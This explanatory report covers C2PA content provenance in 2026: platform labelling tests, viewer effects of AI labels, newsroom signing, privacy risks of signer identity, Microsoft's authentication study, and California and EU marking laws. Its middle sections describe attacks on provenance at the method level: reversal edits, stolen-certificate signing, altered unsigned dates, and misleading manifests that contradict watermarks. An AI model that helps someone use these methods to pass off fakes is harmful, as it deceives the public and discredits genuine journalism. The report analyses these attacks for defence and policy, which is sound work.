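These tests measure whether platforms label content. The testers did not try to forge a signature or change a signed file without breaking its manifest, so a missing label is no evidence that C2PA's cryptography is unsound. The September results suggest that manifests help files get labeled. When the results are added up by tool, platforms labeled files with a verifiable C2PA manifest in 28 of 38 uploads (74%) and other files in 8 of 21 (38%). Some of the files with manifests also carried SynthID, which may explain part of the difference.

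The upload tests also favor the platforms, because the testers left every signal in place. To study ordinary posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched the four platforms for terms such as "flood", "war" and "trump" and examined 400 of the results by hand. They identified 43 deepfakes, of which 14 (33%) carried a platform's AI label. The sample is small, and the researchers may have missed the most convincing fakes. Still, these deepfakes are closer than the test uploads to what Horvitz was worried about, and the platforms labeled them about half as often.

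### Why the labels go missing

Some failures occur because platforms cannot read every signal that generators write. IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, used Indicator's March results to work out which signals each platform reads. Meta's generator wrote "AI-generated" in an ordinary metadata field and did not use C2PA. Instagram appeared to read that field but not C2PA manifests, while LinkedIn appeared to do the reverse. Pinterest read both, but it could not interpret Google's more complex manifests. OpenAI and Google were using different versions of the C2PA specification, so a platform that supported C2PA could still fail to read one company's manifests. IPTC recommends that generators write both the metadata field and a C2PA manifest.

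Conformance may not quickly lead to reliable labelling. In March, YouTube labelled all the test content from OpenAI's models, but in September, four months after OpenAI announced its conformance, YouTube did not label the video of the person in the street. One video is not enough to show that labelling got worse, but it does show that joining the programme did not guarantee a label.

Platforms also display the labels differently. In February 2026, Young and colleagues posted an image on several sites, using one from Microsoft Designer that had a manifest attached. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, displayed the Content Credentials icon automatically. In their examples from Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, the label appeared after the user had chosen to disclose the use of AI, and voluntary disclosure does little against someone who wants to deceive.

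The platforms are still changing their systems. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026 (The News International, *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling*, 2026). In November, X was testing a new way to detect and tag AI posts automatically, according to Hutchinson's *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (2026). YouTube had introduced its own detection system in May, which may explain why it labelled a video in the September test that carried only a visible watermark.

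### How viewers respond

AI labels can also mislead people about posts that lack them. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) combined focus groups with a survey of more than 1,300 people. As intended, the labels made participants less likely to believe false claims that came with AI images. But participants were also more likely to trust false posts without a label and to doubt true posts with one, according to CISPA, a German research centre for information security.

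*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found much the same in two survey experiments with 11,044 people. When only some AI images had labels, the unlabelled content seemed more authentic. Labels also made people less willing to believe and share political news posts, even when the claims were true. People scrolling through a real feed may pay less attention than survey participants did. But if the effect carries over, a platform that labels a third of its deepfakes could make the rest seem more authentic.

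Even a label that people notice may not undo a fake's effect. Clark and Lewandowsky found in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* that deepfake videos can still influence viewers after a warning.

Horvitz's original plan depended on viewers putting more trust in media from a source they can check. *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this. In its experiment, 2,870 British adults saw the same article with either a news agency photograph, with or without a credit, or a matching AI image, with or without a label. Average demand for the outlet's newsletter changed little, and participants remembered poorly where the picture had come from. A photo credit is much simpler than a signed manifest, but the result suggests that many readers will not look for provenance unless they already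 have a reason to doubt a picture.

More detail may help people who do look at the labels. In *Unspectacular Feed*, LeeYouk (2026) built a test feed in which creators could disclose their source images, prompts and altered regions. Fifteen viewers each assessed nine posts about the US-Iran conflict. They used the details to judge whether to trust a post, but they did not always trust what the picture showed, even when they approved of the disclosure.

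However, creators have reasons to disclose less. One creator whom LeeYouk interviewed used AI to extend magazine pictures to fit a layout but did not disclose it, for fear that viewers would assume the whole post was AI-generated and scroll past. The fear has some basis, since LeeYouk cites 13 experiments in which disclosing the use of AI made people less trusted.

### Proving that footage is real

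News organisations kept working towards the original purpose. The European Broadcasting Union's system for sharing news between its members began adding C2PA data in 2024, according to EBU (2024). That October, YouTube introduced a "Captured with a camera" label, and the BBC later tested a pre-release version of Sony's signing camcorder, as Quinn (2025) records.

In July 2026, the Ukrainian public broadcaster Suspilne launched Content Credentials on its website with the BBC's help (CEETV's *BBC*, 2026). According to Suspilne Ukraine, the camera records a photograph's origin when it takes the picture, and the newsroom's transfer and editing services preserve that record. Suspilne then adds its own identity at publication through an extension from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG). Readers can click a small "cr" mark to see who published the picture and how it was edited. Suspilne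 can point to this record when someone dismisses a genuine war photograph as AI, the problem Horvitz described to the Senate in 2022.

The beta version covers only photographs, with audio and video to follow, and the grant paid for just two signing cameras. Pictures from ordinary cameras can still carry Suspilne's signature, but they lack a record from the moment of capture.

Larger broadcasters face similar gaps. Kodera, who reported on an October 2026 media provenance summit in Tokyo, writes that Adobe's Premiere supports the standard but specialist news-editing programs do not. Broadcasters also need support in their archives, video servers and encoders, and a way to send the data over the air to televisions. The "glass-to-glass" path that Horvitz set as a goal in 2019 is therefore still incomplete in many newsrooms.

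### When the manifest names the wrong person

The identity extension that helps Suspilne could harm someone who needs to stay anonymous. In July 2026, WITNESS published a report with seven scenarios in which provenance systems expose people to surveillance. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) quotes one of these scenarios, about a documentary-maker.

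Her distributors require C2PA-enabled software, which prompts her for her name, email address and country during installation. By default, it uses the CAWG extension to attach her account details to every file she exports. The setting to stop this is in an advanced panel she has never opened. One day she films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise. She sends the clip to a press freedom group abroad, meaning to stay anonymous, but the file includes her name.

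The scenario is hypothetical, but it requires no attack and no flaw in the cryptography. Social media platforms might have removed her name along with the rest of the manifest, so keeping manifests intact to make AI labels more reliable could also make a mistake like hers more dangerous. WITNESS also warns that someone could map an activist's movements by collecting the times, places and device details in their published photographs, even if no single file revealed much. The C2PA specification would also allow a government to require journalists to register their identity before publishing with credentials. WITNESS still supports provenance, but wants safeguards while the system is being developed.

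Microsoft had already begun work on part of this problem. In March 2026, four months before the WITNESS report, Paquin (2026) released prototypes that hide who signed a file, described in *Privacy for C2PA signers*. Microsoft Research's *Provenance for Trustworthy Digital Media* lists the work among its projects. C2PA requires an X.509 certificate, and anyone who sees the same certificate on two files can tell that they share a signer. Google's Pixel 10 uses a new certificate for each picture, so viewers cannot link the pictures this way, but the authority that issued the certificates still can.

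One of Paquin's prototypes uses a signature method called BBS. A news agency, for example, could give a photographer a credential containing several facts, and the photographer could later prove only one of them, such as belonging to the agency's network. Even the agency could not tell which member had signed. Using BBS would require a change to the C2PA standard.

In the other prototype, the photographer signs the picture with an ordinary certificate, and software then replaces the identifying parts with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. The proof shows that nobody has changed the picture, that the certificate was valid, and that a trusted authority issued it. Cameras and certificate authorities could keep working as they do now, but existing checking software must be modified to read the result.

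Neither prototype alone would have protected the documentary-maker, because they hide the signer's certificate, and her software had written her name into a separate part of the manifest. C2PA has a way to redact such entries, but she would have had to know the entry was there. A safer default setting would have protected her without any new cryptography.

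## 2026: Microsoft's report on what can be authenticated, and the laws that depend on it

In 2025 Microsoft spent several months studying what provenance methods can establish. The study ran under Horvitz's office, with Jessica Young as co-chair, and Young and colleagues published the results in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, dated January 2026. All twelve authors worked for Microsoft, which had co-founded the standard they were assessing. Malvar, England and Jenks had also helped to develop AMP, so they were assessing their own invention.

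The Microsoft team writes that no method of authenticating media is foolproof, and it expects advanced attackers such as governments to be able to defeat manifests, watermarks and fingerprints. Most of the report is analysis. The team listed possible attacks and worked out what a checking tool would conclude, but did not measure how often those attacks succeed or test how viewers understand the results.

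| Method | What it can show | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | Who signed the file, what the signer stated about its history, and that nobody has changed it since | A screenshot or a platform's processing removes it, and an attacker can attach a new one with false statements |
| Imperceptible watermark | That the media carries a known identifier, even after most ordinary processing | Detectors miss some marks and raise false alarms; skilled attackers can remove a mark or copy it onto other media |
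| Fingerprint | That the media looks or sounds like something in a database | Different files can share a fingerprint, so a person has to check the matches, and the database is expensive at scale |

### Sixty combinations, twenty with high confidence

The report's central result starts from a favourable case, in which a company generates a picture in a secure data centre, signs a manifest, adds a watermark and stores a fingerprint. The watermark and the fingerprint both point to a copy of the manifest on the company's server. After the picture has circulated, a checking tool tests the manifest, the watermark and the fingerprint.

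The manifest test has three outcomes: the manifest is present and its hash matches the file, it is present but the hash doesn't match, or it is missing. The watermark test has five. The watermark may lead to a stored manifest that matches the file, to one that doesn't match, or to a place in the store with no manifest. The tool may also find no watermark, or fail to reach the detector. The fingerprint test has the same five outcomes. Together the tests have 75 combinations of outcomes, and Young and colleagues list 60 that they think could occur.

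| State of the file's own manifest | Combinations | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Present, hash matches | 16 | 16 |
| Present, hash does not match | 22 | 2 |
| Missing | 22 | 2 |

In the first row, the file's own manifest is enough for high confidence, whichever of the 16 possible combinations of results the other two tests give. In the other four high-confidence cases, the watermark leads to the stored manifest, and the hash in that manifest matches the file. This method can authenticate a file even if an attacker has replaced its manifest.

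The 60 combinations are kinds of outcome, and the report does not estimate how common each one is, so the count of 20 does not mean that authentication works a third of the time. A photograph that never had a manifest, watermark or stored fingerprint falls under one combination, and Young and colleagues expect most files to fall under it until C2PA is more widespread. If every camera and platform adopted the standard, most files could have a valid manifest, but the count would still be 20 out of 60.

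Recovery through the watermark is also less useful than it seems, because it gives high confidence only if the platform removed the manifest and left the rest of the hashed data unchanged. Suppose a platform removes the manifest from an AI image and compresses the picture to save space. A checking tool can read the watermark and find the stored manifest, but the picture's hash no longer matches the one in the manifest. The result is therefore low confidence, just as it would be after a malicious edit.

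Young and colleagues suggest that public tools should show only high-confidence results, or at least separate weaker ones clearly, and that forensic investigators should have access to the rest. They are cautious because attackers can use weak signals against genuine pictures. The rule is sensible for news photographs, where a small edit can change the meaning, but harder to defend for AI labels. Viewers mainly want to know whether a generator made the picture, and a watermark that survives compression is decent evidence that it did.

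### Reversal attacks

A reversal attack makes authentic media appear synthetic, or synthetic media appear authentic. Young gave an example in Microsoft's *A new study explores how AI shapes what you can trust online*. A real photograph of a sporting event shows 80% of the crowd cheering for the home team, and the other side claims the crowd is fake. Someone then uses AI to make one insignificant edit to a person in the corner, and current methods classify the picture as AI-generated.

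The report describes how this attack works. The attacker uploads a camera image to an AI tool and uses its "fill" or "erase" function on a minor detail. The tool signs a manifest that accurately records the AI edit. A checker that reads only the watermark then labels the image as synthetic or AI-modified, without showing how little changed. A liar who wants to dismiss the photograph can cite this official-looking result, even though no one forged a signature.

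The proposed remedy is to show a thumbnail of the original and mark the region that changed. Platforms would also have to let users download the full manifest. This should work well for fact-checkers, but it will help fewer people scrolling through a feed, since many of them pay little attention to where pictures come from. The thumbnail also shows only the image the AI tool received, which could itself be fake if it has no earlier manifest.

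In the second scenario, an attacker generates an image, strips its manifest and watermark, and takes a screen capture. The attacker then signs the capture with a certificate stolen from someone's device and adds a statement that a camera took it. The defence is a list of trusted signers that C2PA updates when someone reports a theft. C2PA's conformance programme, which began in 2025, maintains such a list and can revoke certificates. But until someone notices the theft, even a careful checker may accept the image, so a fake that only has to work for a day could succeed before C2PA updates the list.

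The third attack needs no AI. Many cameras record the date and time in unsigned metadata, which an attacker can change to make a current event look old or an old disaster look current. Young and colleagues want checkers to ignore unsigned metadata and cameras to sign theirs. Checkers can start doing this immediately, but they would also be ignoring the correct dates on most existing photographs.

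### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, March 2026) describes an easier way to pass off an AI image as human work than the one in the second scenario. The attacker steals nothing and leaves the watermark in place, but signs the image with a manifest that records an edit in a photo editor and omits the field for AI origin. C2PA does not require signers to fill in that field. The researchers call the result an "Integrity Clash", because the manifest is valid and the watermark is readable, but they contradict each other.

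To test it, they generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, an open image generator, and added Meta's Pixel Seal watermark, which hides 256 bits in the pixels. They made one set with accurate manifests and another with misleading ones. For three more sets, they compressed the watermarked images, cropped them by 10% or simulated a screenshot before adding the misleading manifest. Including the unmarked images and those with only a watermark, they had 3,500 test files.

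The detector counted a watermark as present if it read at least 75% of the bits correctly. It averaged 50.2% on unmarked images, which is what guessing would produce, and 99.9% on marked ones. The lowest score for an altered image was still 90.2%. When the researchers submitted an image with the misleading manifest to the public Content Credentials Verify site, the site displayed it as human-edited and did not mention AI. It did show a warning that the certificate's issuer was not recognised, because the team had made its own certificate.

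Nemecek and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that flags any file with an AI watermark and a valid manifest that doesn't disclose AI. Together with similar rules for the other cases, it sorted all 3,500 files correctly. However, the team controlled both the signing and the detection and used one very robust watermark, which makes the perfect score less impressive. An attacker who removes the watermark would escape the rule. The files also would not have met Microsoft's standard for high confidence, because their certificate was untrusted. The researchers argue, plausibly, that a commercial editor with a trusted certificate would produce the same contradiction, but they did not test this.

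Even so, the experiment exposes a gap in the Microsoft report. In Young and colleagues' procedure, a checker that finds a valid manifest with a matching hash doesn't look at the watermark. Their 60 combinations do not include a file whose own manifest passes while its watermark leads to a stored manifest that doesn't match. An attacker could produce such a file by editing and re-signing a watermarked AI image. Checking the watermark every time would fix this where the checker can read it. This is harder across companies, because many keep their watermark detectors private to protect them from attack.

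### Why the signing device matters

The 20 high-confidence results assume that signing happens in a data centre, where trusted administrators protect the keys and the software. On a personal computer, the owner is usually the administrator and can replace or alter any program, including the one that writes manifests. A security chip such as the Trusted Platform Module can prevent anyone from copying the signing key, but it does much less to stop an unauthorised program on the same machine from using that key to sign a false statement.

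A secure enclave is a protected area of hardware that other software on the device cannot easily read or change. If the key and the program that writes the manifest are both inside it, an attacker cannot tamper with them directly. But the enclave still signs what it receives, so an altered app could get it to sign an AI image described as a photograph. Full protection has to cover the path from the camera sensor as well, which would mean redesigning most PC applications.

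Phones are better protected because Android and iOS can detect when someone has removed the system's restrictions and can certify that the signing program is running unmodified. High-end cameras may also have secure chips. Young and colleagues conclude that conventional offline devices cannot give high-confidence results without such hardware. This is a problem for Horvitz's "glass-to-glass" goal, which begins at the lens, and for witnesses who film without an internet connection.

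Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard lets a signing certificate reflect how secure the signing device or program is. A checker could then treat a picture signed in a data centre differently from one signed on a laptop. At the time of the report, C2PA had no guidance on how to show this to viewers. The authors warn that platforms may confuse people if each handles it differently.

Watermarking on a PC has a similar weakness, because anyone can try to reverse-engineer the software. Li (2026), in *Microsoft Paint and Photos Embed Server-Issued GUIDs as Invisible Watermarks*, reverse-engineered two of Microsoft's own programs. The programs send the user's prompt to a server for moderation, receive an identifier back, and hide it in the pixels of the image that the PC generates. Tracing this process is only a first step toward forging the watermark.

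### Detectors and their errors

Open-source generators can produce fakes with no manifest or watermark, and Young and colleagues see detectors as the main defence against people who misuse such generators. For other media that has evaded manifests, watermarks or fingerprints, they call detectors a last resort. Based on the team's analyses to date, they speculate that Microsoft's own detectors could be about 95% accurate on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them, but they present no test result for this figure. Research they cite found that off-the-shelf detectors scored below 70% on difficult test sets, and that attacks could reduce the share of deepfakes some detectors caught to below 30%. In Microsoft's experiments, training the detector on altered images cut the success rate of one type of attack from 41% to 2%.

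The report also describes a paradox: as a detector improves, people trust it more, so its remaining errors can do more damage. Suppose a newsroom checks 1,000 pictures, of which 20 are fake, with a detector that is right 95% of the time on both real and fake ones. It will catch 19 fakes but also flag 49 genuine pictures, so most of its alarms will be false. It will also miss one fake, which editors may be more willing to publish because it passed.

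Attackers who can query a detector freely can keep adjusting a fake until it passes. Young and colleagues therefore recommend giving detectors only to trusted partners, limiting the number of queries and hiding confidence scores. They also want extra safeguards before any company opens a watermark detector to the public.

### Did Microsoft commit to its own advice?

According to the report, authentication can be very reliable for an unaltered file signed in a secure environment, but is much less reliable in other cases. The Decoder, a technology news site, presented the report as evidence that media authentication doesn't work reliably, which is too broad, but it was right that the findings conflict with what new laws assume.

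In Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*, Horvitz and two colleagues wrote that work was "already underway across our products". They named no products or deadlines and did not promise to adopt the recommendations. Some later practice is consistent with the report, though it is evidence only of partial adoption and does not establish a company-wide commitment. According to Li, Paint adds both C2PA metadata and an imperceptible watermark to AI images, roughly the combination that Young and colleagues favour.

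### Laws that ask for permanent marks

California's AI Transparency Act requires companies that make AI generators to put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio they produce. The mark must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. Young and colleagues object that such marks don't exist. Novices can remove visible marks, and they cite research in which experts removed invisible ones almost perfectly with little damage to the picture or sound.

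Microsoft makes AI generators and would benefit from lighter legal duties, but the evidence supports its position here. Josh Becker, the state senator behind the law, made a similar point in June 2026, conceding that some marking methods could not yet withstand attacks or certain changes, such as file compression. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes his statement in *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026).

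SB 1000, his bill to amend the Act, became law on September 30, 2026 and took effect immediately, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The text published by CalMatters (2026) keeps the disputed phrase and extends it, so the hidden mark must now be extraordinarily difficult to remove "or tamper with". The qualifier about technical feasibility also remains, so companies can argue that they need only do what current technology allows, though how much that protects them will depend on enforcement.

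SB 1000 did address another of the report's objections by removing the duty to offer users a visible mark. Young and colleagues had warned that people may trust these marks even though they are easy to forge. The bill also removed the threshold of one million monthly users, so the law now covers small generators too.

| Date | What California requires |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | Makers of AI generators add hidden marks and provide a free checking tool |
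| January 1, 2027 | Large platforms detect, keep and display provenance data; hosting sites may not knowingly offer generators that don't add the marks |
| January 1, 2028 | New cameras and recorders sold in the state offer users the option to add provenance data |

The 2027 and 2028 duties come from amendments passed in 2025. The platform rule directly addresses the stripping of manifests, but keeping the old manifest is not enough if the platform compresses the picture. It would then need to sign a new one, much as AMP expected delivery networks to do. Young and colleagues suggest that platforms explore this.

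They also warn that the rules for cameras and platforms could spread unsigned metadata, because the law refers to data that follows "widely adopted specifications". SB 1000 still defines provenance data this way and does not require a signature, so a platform could comply by displaying a date that anyone can edit, which would help the attacker in the third scenario.

SB 1000 requires the checking tool to be public, accept uploads and work through other software, all of which would help someone trying to defeat a watermark. But the law also lets companies set reasonable limits on access to prevent misuse, which would allow at least some of the safeguards the report recommends.

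WITNESS (2026) supported SB 1000 but asked for a change to its exemption for "minor modifications". The final law still treats cropping as minor, so an AI tool that only crops a picture does not have to add a mark. But a crop can remove a person needed to understand the scene. Young and colleagues acknowledge that cosmetic edits are difficult to separate from ones that change the meaning, and prefer to show viewers what changed.

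In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. They must do so as far as is technically feasible, given the state of the art, but the marks need not be permanent. Providers that do not comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since late July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028. Maxwell (2026) reported in *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* that the first phase of the marking rules still began at the start of August.

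Unlike California's law, the EU rule covers text, where marking is weakest. Microsoft cites Article 50 when explaining the marks it adds to AI-generated text in its office software. But Young and colleagues note that paraphrasing can defeat any text watermark and that detectors do worse on short passages. Text marks can also mislead when they work. Masnick objects that a label showing only that someone used AI does not distinguish a non-native speaker who wants help with English from someone trying to deceive.
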